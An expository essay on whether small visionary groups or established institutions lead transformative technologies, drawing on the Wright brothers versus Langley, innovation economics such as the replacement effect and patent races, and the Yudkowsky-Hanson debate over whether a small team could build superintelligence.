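# Do small visionary groups or established institutions lead transformative technologies?

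## What it means to lead a technology

Historians and economists disagree about who creates world-changing technologies. Some give most of the credit to small groups of enthusiasts who take an idea seriously while most experts ignore it. Others give it to states, armies, universities and large firms, arguing that only they have the money and staff to make an idea work on a large scale. In a common compromise, the hand-over view, visionary groups start technologies and established institutions scale and control them. The dispute is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), where some of the leading companies began as small groups of believers.

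A visionary group is a small circle that works on a technology because its members believe it is important, before ordinary commercial, military or academic reasons would justify the effort. The amateur rocket societies of the 1920s and 1930s qualify, but a start-up entering a proven market does not, however small and fervent it is, because an ordinary investor would already see a reason to fund it. An established institution is a state, army, large firm or university that already has money, staff and standing when the technology appears. A company can therefore begin as a visionary group and be an established institution when the next technology appears.

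A transformative technology changes how a large part of an economy, an army or daily life works. The economic historian Joel Mokyr coined the word "macroinvention" for something close to this. Peter Meyer (2025), in *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918*, applies the word to the airplane, which changed what people thought possible and what they expected to happen. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, would belong in the same class. Arguments about who will build AGI often refer to compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and to frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time.

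### Four stages

"Who led?" sounds like a question with one answer. It usually has several, because a technology passes through stages that call for different things.

1. **Idea.** Someone becomes convinced that the thing is possible and worth pursuing, and works out roughly how. This takes time and conviction, and often very little money.
2. **First working demonstration.** A machine does the thing, perhaps only once and badly.
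3. **Scaling up.** People learn to make it in quantity, reliably, for users who had no part in inventing it. Factories, trained staff and large sums come in here.
4. **Control over use.** Somebody decides what the technology is for, who may have it and on what terms.

Two people can agree on every fact about a technology and still disagree about who led it, if one means who first demonstrated it and the other means who manufactured it. The airplane is a good example because the lead changed hands quickly and the records are unusually complete.

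### The airplane, from hobby to war industry

No institution controlled early work on flying machines. In the late nineteenth century, engineers, scientists and hobbyists, mostly in France, Britain, Germany and the United States, experimented with steerable balloons, gliders and flapping-wing machines. Meyer has collected about 14,000 aeronautical patents from 1880 to 1918 and short biographies of the people behind them. Among those who entered the field before 1900 and whose occupation Meyer could identify, fewer than a third were engineers. Over the whole period, the non-engineers included dentists, jewellers, farmers and clergymen. They rarely wrote of starting a business. Firms were applicants on only 1.3% of the patents from 1880 to 1899.

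These people mostly gave their results away. *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* (Meyer, 2013) describes how they published, met in clubs, wrote letters, visited one another, and treated patents more as a form of publication than as property. The engineer Octave Chanute corresponded with experimenters in America and Europe and passed information among them. The Library of Congress has published part of a letter Chanute received in December 1898 from George Spratt, a physician turned farmer in Pennsylvania. Spratt had been studying birds "in complete isolation from others interested" and wanted to know how to keep up.

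Meyer's economic model in *Network of Tinkerers* offers an explanation for why people developing a technology share their results. Someone who wants a machine to exist but sees no way to profit from it loses nothing by sharing a result, and gains whatever the others share in return. The arrangement lasts until a member sees a product worth selling and so has a reason to leave, found a firm and do research privately. Meyer built the model partly from the airplane case, so its fit to that case is not an independent test, but it does explain why openness tends to occur in the early stages.

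Wilbur Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, with his younger brother Orville, joined this exchange in 1899 with a letter to the Smithsonian Institution, the American national museum and research body. In the letter, which *Information, Please* reprints, Wilbur wrote that he expected flight to come from "a large number of independent workers" and hoped only to add his "mite". The Smithsonian sent back four pamphlets and a reading list. So an established institution helped at little expense at the idea stage, by passing on what enthusiasts had already found.

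The first working demonstration came on December 17, 1903, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, when the Wright brothers made four powered flights, the longest of 852 feet. In *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*, their authorized biographer, Fred Kelly (1940), reports Orville's estimate that the whole effort cost less than $1,000 in cash, including train fares, over more than three years. With a fair wage for the brothers' own labor, the total would still have been under $2,000. These figures rest on one man's memory more than thirty years later, but Kelly insists that nobody else put in money, and he dismisses stories of a mortgaged house, a sold farm and rich backers in Dayton.

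Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian, had far more to work with. In 1896 he had flown an unmanned steam-driven model for over half a mile, and that success led the War Department to grant $50,000 for a machine that could carry a pilot. Charles Abbot, a later head of the Smithsonian, insisted in *The Relations Between the Smithsonian Institution and the Wright Brothers* (1928) that this was all the public money Langley received for the project, not the $100,000 commonly claimed. The online history *Rebuilding a Reputation* puts the total at $73,000 by including what Langley borrowed from internal Smithsonian funds. By that figure, Langley spent more than 36 times as much as the Wrights did in total.

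On October 7, 1903, a catapult on a houseboat launched Langley's machine over the Potomac River, and it slid straight into the water. On the second attempt, on December 8, the rear wings folded at launch and the pilot nearly drowned. The Army refused further money, concluding that "we are still far from the ultimate goal". The Wrights flew nine days after that crash.

Langley evidently had enough money, and his engine was about four times as powerful as the Wrights', but it sat in a weak frame with primitive controls. The Wrights had decided early that balance was the unsolved part of the problem, and they began with a five-foot kite whose wings Wilbur could twist by pulling cords.

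Langley ran an institution, but he also believed in human flight, so this was not simply a contest between believers and bureaucrats. Wilbur later wrote that Langley's known faith in human flight was among the influences that drew the brothers in. Two aeronautics officials who reviewed the matter for the Smithsonian in 1925 thought that Langley's machine could have flown if the launch had gone well. Their opinion looks weak now, because the machine had made short hops in 1914 only after extensive alterations, and in 1942 the Smithsonian published the list of changes and withdrew its claim. Still, the two budgets show that in 1903 a pair of self-financed hobbyists could reach the demonstration stage, and that a state's backing did not guarantee reaching it.

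By October 1905 Wilbur Wright could stay up for 38 minutes and cover 24 miles, yet for some time hardly anybody outside Dayton noticed. Public flights drew attention, and the industry began to grow. A wave of new airplane makers appeared in 1908, and aeronautical patent applications more than quadrupled between 1907 and 1910. But the new firms lacked customers. An airplane often cost between $5,000 and $10,000, according to the National Park Service's *Dayton, Aviation, and the First World War*, so only governments and the rich could buy one.

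Governments in Europe spent far more on aviation than the United States did. The Park Service puts French public spending in 1913 at $7.4 million and German spending at $5 million, against $125,000 in the United States, which was less than Mexico spent. The French figure may include gifts, because a table that the U.S. Naval Institute printed in December 1912 gives the same total as $6.4 million from the government plus $1 million in donations from the public. When war broke out in 1914, the French military had 260 airplanes and the American military had six.

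Then, in May 1917, Congress voted $640 million for military aviation, more than five thousand times the 1913 sum. The existing airplane makers had never adopted mass production, so many of the orders went to large companies from the automobile industry. Car makers dominated engine production, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The U.S. Aircraft Industry During World War I*, and the Navy built its own factory in Philadelphia, partly to keep a check on private costs and profits. By late 1918 the industry employed at least 175,000 people. Firms were also applicants on a larger share of Meyer's patents, 24.3% in 1915–18 compared with 8% in 1911–14.

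Institutions led the scaling-up stage in the sense that they had the money and gave the orders, but that does not mean they did the job well. Washington ordered 2,000 copies of a British fighter and 3,000 of a French one, cancelled the French order, and then ordered 1,000 of a British variant. No American-built copy of either type reached Europe.

The same institutions also gained control over how airplanes were used. The Wrights had tried to keep some control through their patents, and their company spent years suing competitors. When the United States entered the war, the government pushed the feuding firms into a patent pool that let each use the others' patents for a fee. The largest payments, $2 million, went to the Wright and Curtiss companies, but Wilbur had died in 1912 and Orville had sold out to investors in 1915. A new manufacturer, Dayton-Wright, won big military contracts with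 Orville's name on its letterhead, but he owned no part of it and had little to do with running it. Meanwhile, armies decided what airplanes were for and called for specialized types to scout, chase other airplanes and drop bombs.

About a decade passed between the first public exhibitions and the $640 million. Enthusiasts led aviation in 1903 but no longer did in 1917.

### The share of breakthroughs and the odds of success

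The share of all breakthroughs that comes from visionary groups is different from the chance that any one visionary group will succeed. People often cite the Wright story as a reason to back small groups in general, but this confuses the two. They can support opposite conclusions, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that 1,000 visionary groups are at work on various technologies and that each has a 1% chance of a breakthrough. Suppose also that 20 institutional programs are under way and that each has a 25% chance. On average:

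| | Attempts | Chance each | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visionary groups | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 990 |
| Institutional programs | 20 | 25% | 5 | 15 |

The groups produce 10 of the 15 breakthroughs, or two thirds, even though each group is 25 times less likely to succeed than each program. Their share depends on the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of each, and there are many more groups than programs.

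Which figure matters depends on who is asking. A government that wants to know where the next surprise will come from should look at the share and watch the groups. Someone deciding whether to join a particular group, or to trust its forecasts, needs the odds, which are far below two thirds. A funder must also consider cost. If each hypothetical group spent what the Wrights did ($2,000) and each program spent what Langley did ($73,000), a success would cost $200,000 through groups and $292,000 through programs. Groups with long odds can therefore be worth funding when each attempt is cheap and the funder can back a great many.

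People easily confuse the two questions because of survivorship bias, the error of judging from the cases that survived because the failures are out of view. Someone asked to list famous breakthroughs in the invented world would name the 10 groups and 5 programs that succeeded and leave out the 990 groups that failed.

Incomplete records can even reverse the ranking. Suppose, again with an invented number, that every success leaves a record, and so do all 15 failed programs, since they had budgets and annual reports, but that only one in fifty of the failed groups does. A historian searching the archives then finds 10 successful groups and about 20 failed ones, and 5 successful programs against 15 failed ones. Groups seem to succeed a third of the time and programs only a quarter. The historian has counted everything correctly and still has the order upside down. (Where armies keep their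 failures secret, the bias would run the other way.)

A similar thinning-out happened in aviation. Meyer found from their biographies that most of the people who entered the field between 1908 and 1910 filed a single patent, perhaps in several countries, and then vanished. They came too late to count as failed rivals of the Wrights, but they show how little trace an ordinary participant leaves. Langley's failure, by contrast, is famous. His project had public money, so newspapers and congressmen mocked it, and the Smithsonian spent decades defending it.

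Estimating the odds properly requires a list of everyone who tried, whether or not they succeeded. Meyer's collection is a step towards such a list for flight, and it shows how hard one is to make. A list based only on patents would omit the aeronautical work of Lawrence Hargrave and Alberto Santos-Dumont, two of the most important experimenters of the period, who declined on principle to patent it.

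## The case that small visionary groups lead

The best argument for small groups is about motives more than talent. Some projects in their early years make no sense to an army, a company or a university, so only people with unusual reasons start them. In *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited*, the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge contrasts two theories of how a technology like spaceflight advances. One is that markets and politics, working normally, produce progress in small steps. The other, which Bainbridge defends, is that a revolutionary change sometimes needs a social movement whose members want more than profit, military advantage or scientific results.

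### From isolated thinkers to institutions

Bainbridge distinguishes four levels of social coordination. The lowest is parallel behavior, in which people do roughly the same thing for similar reasons without influencing one another, as when George Spratt studied birds alone in Pennsylvania. Collective behavior begins when such people find one another and coordinate informally, as builders of flying machines did through Octave Chanute's letters. Sociologists also class fads and panics as collective behavior. A social movement forms when the participants set up formal organizations around a goal. Bainbridge dates the start of the spaceflight movement to the founding of volunteer societies in Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The highest level is the institution, such as a government space program. Institutions often absorb successful movements, and bureaucratic inertia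 then tends to replace the early enthusiasm.

Bainbridge's case depends on the claim that institutions left to themselves would have started much later or never. Enthusiasts who came first would have made no difference if an army or a company would have started a few years later anyway. His best evidence is what happened to spaceflight once institutions ran it, which on his reading shows that they go only as far as conventional motives take them. Writing thirty years after astronauts had last left low-Earth orbit, he observed that governments and companies had largely perfected the satellites that serve ordinary needs on Earth, such as communications, weather observation and reconnaissance, but had not adopted the settlement of other planets as a practical goal. He could find no commercial reason to go much beyond the Moon, and voters were not pressing for it. In 1973, 7.8% of Americans wanted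 more money for space, and in 1998 the figure was 10.8%.

Another explanation is that governments considered space settlement and correctly judged it a poor use of money. Bainbridge's evidence cannot show which explanation is correct. It does support the narrower claim that when the next step has no conventional benefit, someone with an unconventional reason has to push for it. Some historians of rocketry give more weight to the demands of the German and Soviet states than to the enthusiasts. Bainbridge replies that these historians are describing later phases, though he concedes that it is debatable when institutions took control.

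Groups with unconventional reasons for pursuing a technology can also fail. Bainbridge found that the pro-space groups founded since the Apollo Moon landings had achieved no significant breakthrough, and that religious movements oriented towards space tend to pursue it by supernatural means. Members of one, Heaven's Gate, killed themselves to travel to another world. He proposes a new movement in which people would archive their personalities in a database and earn a second life on a distant planet by helping to build an interstellar civilization. He suggests that optimists launch many such movements in the hope that one works, which makes sense only if most of them are likely to fail.

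### Why believers start first

Bainbridge's movements have unusual goals, but believing that success is more likely than others think is enough to make somebody move first. As a hypothetical example, suppose the first step towards a technology costs $10 million and success would pay $1 billion. The step is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of success above 1%. An institution that puts it at 0.5% expects to get back $5 million and declines, while a believer who puts it at 5% expects $50 million and starts.

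Believers can lead even when they overestimate their chance of success. If the true chance is 0.5%, then 200 such groups will spend 2,000 between them and produce, on average, one success worth 1,000. As a class they lose half their money, but they are the ones who create the technology, because everyone who judged the odds correctly chose not to try. If the true chance is 5%, then 20 groups spend 200 to get the same success, and the institutions have missed a profitable investment. Since believers lead in both cases, a famous breakthrough by believers is weak evidence that they are good judges of what will work.

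Estimates differ most at the idea stage, when there is little evidence to constrain them, so a few people are likely to be far above the 1% line even if the typical expert is well below it. The economist Kenneth Arrow similarly argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that there is little basis early in an inquiry for preferring one line of investigation to another, so it is better to start with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as information comes in. Scattered groups with odd convictions supply that variety without anyone planning it.

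An institution risks embarrassment as well as money. Suppose it raises its estimate of the chance of success to 1.2%. It now expects 12 for an outlay of 10, but if a failure would embarrass its director by the equivalent of 3, the director will still say no. Samuel Langley suffered this kind of embarrassment when his airplane failed, whereas the Wright brothers had much less standing to lose.

Believers may also want the technology for its own sake. Someone might agree with the institution that the chance of success is 0.5%, but value success at another 2,000 beyond the money because people would at last be able to fly. That person expects 15 and goes ahead without being more optimistic than the institution. Arrow also stressed motives other than money, and noted that most basic research took place outside industry, in universities, in government and among private individuals. But universities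 and government are established institutions, so visionary groups are not alone in working for something other than profit.

Arrow's views on risk are similarly mixed. He argued that private business invests too little in research because the results are uncertain and the inventor can capture only part of their value. Insurance against a failed invention works poorly, he thought, because an insured inventor has less reason to succeed. A large corporation can partly solve this problem by running many small projects and acting as its own insurer. But Arrow also thought that individual talents counted for "a good deal more than the firm as an organization", and proposed giving research contracts to individuals, who could rent the equipment they needed.

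### Why incumbents hold back

A company that already sells a product has a further reason to wait. Suppose it earns 100 from that product, and an innovation would replace the product and earn 150. The company would gain only 50, because it would lose the old 100, while an outsider would gain the full 150. If the innovation costs 80 to develop, the outsider would come out 70 ahead, but the company would end up 30 worse off than if it had done nothing. This is Arrow's argument. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Richard Gilbert, 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, credits the economist Jean Tirole with its usual name, the replacement effect.

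Arrow proved the result for inventions that lower the cost of production. He compared a monopolist whom nobody can challenge with an inventor who licenses the invention to a competitive industry. If the invention is so good that the old method can no longer compete, the monopolist's profit rises from P to P′, a gain of P′ − P, while the independent inventor gains all of P′. The formulas are different for smaller inventions, but the monopolist still has less incentive to invent.

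Arrow also showed that the ratio between the two incentives shrinks as the invention gets better. In the example above, the outsider's gain is three times the company's. If the innovation were worth 10,000 instead of 150, the outsider would gain 10,000 and the company 9,900, a difference of about 1%. The replacement effect therefore gives incumbents much less reason to neglect a transformative technology than a modest improvement, provided they recognize it as transformative.

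The conclusion also depends on Arrow's assumptions. A monopolist who fears that a rival will innovate first may hurry to preempt it. A monopolist who develops a new product, rather than a cheaper way of making an old one, can also keep selling the old product alongside it. In one model of this situation, *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that a monopolist has a stronger incentive to innovate than a newcomer who must compete with the old product's seller, as long as the new product is the better of the two.

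Arrow's monopolist understands the invention but has little reason to want it. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied companies that did want the next product and often spent heavily on it, but still failed. They argue that a company needs to understand both a product's components and how those components work together, which they call its architecture. An architectural innovation changes the architecture but keeps the basic ideas behind the components. A portable fan would be an architectural innovation for a maker of large ceiling fans. It has a blade, a motor and controls like the old product, but the motor now sits in the room with the blade, and their sizes, weights and noise affect one another in new ways.

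Companies store their knowledge of architecture in habits. The blade engineers meet the motor engineers every week because blades and motors used to affect each other. The people who design the controls have learned which facts about the motor they can ignore. When a problem comes up, everyone first tries what worked last time. These habits save effort while the design is stable, and after a while nobody notices them. When the architecture changes, a newcomer has no such habits to unlearn, but the company's engineers see familiar parts, believe they understand the new product, and go on discussing the wrong things.

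Henderson and Clark tested the idea on the makers of photolithographic aligners, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. They collected data on every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The aligners' architecture changed four times, and each time a new entrant took the lead. The shares below are based on inflation-adjusted sales over the whole period.

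| Type of machine | Leading firm | An earlier leader |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity aligner | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanning projection aligner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| Stepper, first generation | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Stepper, second generation | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

Kasper Instruments had about half the market for contact aligners in 1973, when it added a feature that held the patterned mask slightly away from the wafer to prevent damage to either. The mechanism that set this gap had hardly mattered in the old machines but was critical in the new ones. Kasper modified it only slightly, and when customers complained of inaccuracy, the company blamed their processing, which had usually been the cause in the past. Its engineers examined Canon's rival machine, overlooked the redesigned gap mechanism, and pronounced the machine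 "merely a copy" of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981, partly because of this mistake about the machine's architecture and partly because of manufacturing problems and frequent changes of management.

This is good evidence that experience can blind a company, but much weaker evidence for visionary groups, because the newcomers to this industry were often established institutions from another one. Canon and Nikon were large, long-established makers of cameras and lenses, though Kasper was a small firm founded in 1968. Sony supports the case for small groups better. In the 1950s, engineers at the American company RCA built a prototype portable transistor radio, but RCA saw little reason to pursue it. Sony, then small and fairly new, entered the American market with such radios, and for years it made them with technology licensed from RCA.

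The best-known theory of why incumbents fail comes from Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School, who argued that good management itself can be the cause. A well-run company listens to its best customers and keeps improving its product for them until it exceeds what ordinary customers can use. A newcomer then offers something worse by the usual measures but simpler, cheaper or more convenient, and sells it to people the leading company does not much want to serve. Christensen called such an innovation disruptive. The leading company could respond, but it sees little profit in doing so until the newcomer's product is good enough to take over the main market. The theory would help explain why institutions ignore a visionary group's first working demonstration, which is usually poor.

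In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory on 77 cases from two of Christensen's books. They asked experts on each industry whether four elements of the theory were present.

| Element of the theory | Cases, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
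| The improvements exceeded customers' needs | 17 |
| Incumbents could have responded but did not | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Some incumbents had no way to respond. Regulation, for instance, prevented American airlines from competing on price until 1978. Some predictions were also wrong. Christensen and a co-author warned that makers of 2.5-inch disk drives would lose out to 1.8-inch drives, but the smaller drives disappeared and 2.5-inch became one of the industry's two dominant formats.

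Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) partly defends Christensen's theory. It argues that because the theory concerns well-run companies, a fair test would use only the 53 cases in which incumbents were improving their products, and would drop the second element as a side issue. Dropping that element would help the theory, since it rules out more cases than any other. But the post also argues for a stricter fourth element, because Christensen predicted that companies would fail, not just flounder. Baatartogtokh replied that Christensen and his co-author had handpicked all 77 cases, so the sample was already unusually favorable to the theory. Even in that sample, almost two fifths of the incumbents did not flounder. Incumbents often respond badly to newcomers, but not reliably enough for a small group to count on it.

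### A small team and superintelligence

The most extreme case for small groups concerns AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expected that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in essentially every field, would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. The argument is that if existing programs are only a few insights short of general intelligence, a small team can find those insights, and money is no substitute for them. The first team to succeed then has a program that can improve its own design, and each improvement helps it find the next. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom*, a 2023 review of his predictions, Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours rather than years. Supporters and critics call this "foom". *Tracing the steps* recounts that in a 2011 debate Yudkowsky described the starting point as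 "a brain in a box in a basement".

His opponent in that debate was the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges from 2008 onwards. Hanson listed conditions under which one competitor can pull far ahead of the rest. One is "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Another is that little information leaks to rivals, who could use it to copy the leader. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work.

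Hanson doubted that AI would meet these conditions, and used the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a test case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. If a head start and a self-improving toolkit were enough, this group should have outpaced everyone else. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not fed back strongly enough into the team's own ability, whereas an AI's improvements to itself would.

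The 2023 review concluded that Hanson's predictions had done a little better. Yudkowsky had expected that a human-level mind could run on a 2008 home computer, and had greatly underestimated the importance of compute. Much of the progress in the following years came from running older methods on far more of it. Several readers disagreed with the review. One suggested that researchers in 2008 might have gained more from later papers on AI algorithms than from a shipment of modern chips, because they had little use for the chips without the algorithms. Nobody can test this, but it shows how hard it is to divide the credit between ideas and hardware when each depended on the other.

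In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes defends a version of the basement scenario that does not require self-improvement. He argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, do not have. His evidence is the human brain, whose design has to fit into a fairly small genome and changed little after humans split from chimpanzees. People with brains of this design went on to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a learning method with these powers exists, though neuroscientists do not yet know what it is.

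Byrnes therefore guesses that training a human-level AI from scratch would take about one gaming graphics card, or a thousandth of the compute used to train the leading LLM of 2022. Once the new method was doing anything impressive, he expects that reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research, over at most about two years. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on LLMs, implies millions of person-years for the same gap. Byrnes attributes the difference to how the two kinds of AI learn. LLMs become useful early by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, so most of the difficulty would come before it could do anything impressive.

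Yudkowsky and Byrnes rely on different assumptions about undiscovered algorithms. Yudkowsky's original argument requires a few insights good enough to start a chain of self-improvement. Byrnes's requires a single compact method so powerful when it first works that self-improvement hardly matters. Both assume that the algorithms run on cheap hardware and that large companies will not find them first.

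One objection is that if such a method existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes grants that sudden, very profitable breakthroughs that could have come much earlier are rare, but names a few, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also argues that an answer can look simple in hindsight and still take a great deal of work to find, and compared the missing method to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that no one had solved despite a million-dollar prize. Another objection is that LLMs will discover the new method. Byrnes expects them to remain research aids, much like programming software. If they become capable researchers instead, the companies with the strongest LLMs may also be the first to find a simple core of intelligence, if there is one.

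A commenter on the essay raised a more damaging objection, that weaker and less efficient versions of a new method usually come first. If the finished method needs one graphics card, an early version that is 10,000 times less efficient needs 10,000, which a large AI company has and a group in a basement does not. The company could therefore build a powerful system with the early version and combine it with its existing LLMs. The commenter expected this to happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A method with a simple core might also still take a long time to develop. The commenter estimated that thirty pages would be enough to explain the core of modern LLMs, which took many years to develop.

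Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck let a system do impressive work but kept it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and he cannot see what that bottleneck would be. The commenter suggests efficiency, which improves slowly in most technologies. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like method does almost nothing until it is nearly complete, owning a large cluster gives little advantage. But if a crude version already does useful work, whoever has the most compute benefits first, even if the idea came from a small group.

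## The case that established institutions lead or take over

The economist Joseph Schumpeter took each side of this dispute at different times. In 1911 he credited new products and methods mainly to entrepreneurs who founded new businesses, and remarked that stagecoach owners were generally not the people who built railways. By 1942, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, he thought that large firms with research departments were taking over the entrepreneur's job. He argued that teams of salaried specialists were turning invention into routine work, which a giant company could organize without a visionary.

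One argument for established institutions is that they can sustain research for longer. A firm in a fiercely competitive market earns little more than its costs, so it can't spend much on research that may take ten years to pay off. Large firms offer a more stable platform for research, according to Gilbert's summary of Schumpeter's later view.

Some inventions are also worth more to larger firms. Suppose a new process costs $1 million to develop and cuts the cost of making a product by $1 a unit. A firm that makes 10 million units a year recovers the money in five weeks, while a firm that makes 100,000 needs ten years. An inventor without a factory could in principle sell licenses to every manufacturer and collect most of the savings, but Gilbert explains that this often fails because patents in many industries give little protection against imitators. An inventor who relies on secrecy instead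 has to teach the method to a customer, who may then stop paying.

The evidence for Schumpeter's later view is mixed. Gilbert found modest support for the idea that better production processes are worth more to large firms. For new products, he found little evidence that monopoly or concentrated markets promote innovation, and some evidence that competition does. Since transformative technologies usually begin as new products, the case that large firms lead is stronger for scaling up a technology than for first demonstrating it.

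### Racing to keep a market

Large firms also face the replacement effect, which makes an innovation less attractive to a company whose own profits it would destroy. In 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out that the incentive changes if a rival will otherwise get the innovation. Arrow's monopolist keeps its old profit by doing nothing, whereas a company facing such a rival loses part of that profit whether it innovates or not.

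Take the company that earns 100 from its old product and could earn 150 with a new one. If a rival brings out the new product first, competition cuts the company's profit to 60, and the rival earns 50. The innovation is now worth 150 − 60 = 90 to the company but only 50 to the rival. In a race for the patent, the rival would spend at most 50, so the company can spend 51, win, and end up with 99 instead of 60. (It would still prefer that nobody had thought of the invention, since it used to earn 100.)

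In general, let M be the company's profit if it gets the innovation, I its profit if the rival does, and E the rival's profit. The company will outbid the rival if M − I is greater than E, or equivalently if M is greater than I + E. This is usually true, because two competitors undercut each other and together earn less than a monopolist would. It can be false if the company is bad at the new business, like the aligner makers that Henderson and Clark studied. If such a company could earn only 105 from the new product, the innovation would be worth 45 to it, and the rival would outbid it.

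The argument also assumes that the company sees the rival coming, that a patent keeps the rival out, and that the side that spends more is sure to win. Jennifer Reinganum, another economist, dropped the last assumption. In her model, spending more only improves the chance of success, so the rival may fail, and then the company keeps its old 100. The less likely the rival is to succeed, the more the company has to lose by replacing its own product.

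How much this matters depends on what happens to the old product. Arrow called an innovation drastic if it is so good that the old technology no longer limits what the winner can charge. In that case the winner earns the full 150, whoever it is, and the loser earns nothing. With these invented numbers, the innovation has the following value to each side:

| Rival's chance of success if the company does nothing | Ordinary innovation: company | Ordinary innovation: rival | Drastic innovation: company | Drastic innovation: rival |
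|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| 50% | 70 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 10% | 54 | 50 | 60 | 150 |

Uncertainty shrinks the company's advantage when an innovation is ordinary. When it is drastic, neither side starts with an advantage, so any uncertainty favors the rival. Reinganum therefore found cases in which a monopolist is more likely to lose its position to a newcomer than to keep it. In a later model, Reinganum let innovations follow one another, so that each winner holds a monopoly only until a more inventive challenger replaces it. Schumpeter had called this process creative destruction in the same 1942 book in which he praised the giant firm.

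A transformative technology is probably closer to the drastic case, but it would also be worth so much that the old product's profits would hardly matter. So neither the replacement effect nor preemption helps much in predicting who will lead it. Leadership depends more on who believes the technology will work, who has the skill to build it, and who can pay for it.

### How the lead changes hands

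Gilbert and Newbery thought that an established company might win a patent race even if it was worse at research. Suppose the company must spend 85 to develop a product that its rival could develop for 45. The company will still go ahead, because the innovation is worth 90 to it. Stephen Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that this assumes the winner can't sell the patent. If it can, the company does better by letting the rival do the research and then buying the patent. At a price of 70, the rival makes a profit of 25, compared with 5 from entering the market. The company ends up with 80, compared with 65 from doing the research itself.

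Gans and Stern (2000) reach a similar result in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*. A newcomer whose research succeeds licenses the invention to the established company and stays out of the market, because a monopoly earns more profit for the two to share than they would earn as competitors. Where patents are weak, established companies do research partly to negotiate better licensing terms.

This is the hand-over view in economic form, but it describes newcomers who want money. A visionary group may also care about who uses its technology and for what. If the group in the example valued keeping control at another 45, the patent would be worth 95 to it, and it would refuse even the company's best offer of 90.

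In 1986 the economist David Teece explained why inventors often need established companies. Firms that invent a product often earn less from it than firms that copy it, and Teece attributed this to complementary assets, the other things needed to profit from an invention, such as factories, sales networks or, for AI, data centers. These assets matter little if an inventor can rent them easily. But if they are specialized and few firms own them, and the invention is easy to copy, their owners tend to get the profit. Teece thought they mattered most after an industry had settled on a standard design, because firms then begin to compete on volume and price.

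One of his examples was the CT scanner, which builds up images of slices through the body from X-rays. The British music and electronics company EMI developed it and brought it to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complicated machine. EMI had little experience of providing either, but General Electric, which already sold medical equipment, had that experience. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight. EMI was itself an established institution, so the case shows that owning the right assets matters, and a visionary group is even less likely to have them.

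Such assets cost money, and the cost of the next step can by itself shift the lead from one party to another. In the earlier example, an institution gave a technology that would pay $1 billion a 0.5% chance of success and declined to take the $10 million first step, so believers took it instead. Now suppose that the believers produce a working demonstration, the institution's estimate rises to 50%, and the next step costs $300 million. The institution now expects to get back $500 million, so both parties want to continue, but only the institution can pay the $300 million.

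By Bayes' rule, a demonstration that raises an institution's estimate of a technology's chance of success from 0.5% to 50% must be about 200 times as likely to turn out well if the technology is going to succeed as if it isn't. The same evidence would take the believers from 5% to about 91%. They were ten times as confident as the institution before the demonstration and are less than twice as confident after it. A successful demonstration therefore removes much of the believers' main advantage, which was their unusual conviction.

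A weaker demonstration can leave the technology without funding. Spending $300 million on the next step makes sense only to someone who puts the chance of success above 30%. If the demonstration raises the institution's estimate to only 20%, the institution expects to lose $100 million and declines, and the believers still can't pay for the step themselves.

When the institution goes ahead, it expects to gain $200 million, and the group's share depends on bargaining. If the institution can copy the demonstration, it may not need the group. If the group has a strong patent or knows something that is hard to teach, and several institutions want it, their competing bids may give the group most of the $200 million. The group can then also ask for a say in what the institution builds. Or it can raise the $300 million from investors and become an institution itself, though the investors will probably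 want a say too.

### Big rewards and rare secrets

Yudkowsky's small team needs what the investor Peter Thiel calls a secret, important knowledge that few people have and that gives them an edge. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted that secrets this big are common. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in writing with several colleagues in the fall of 2021.

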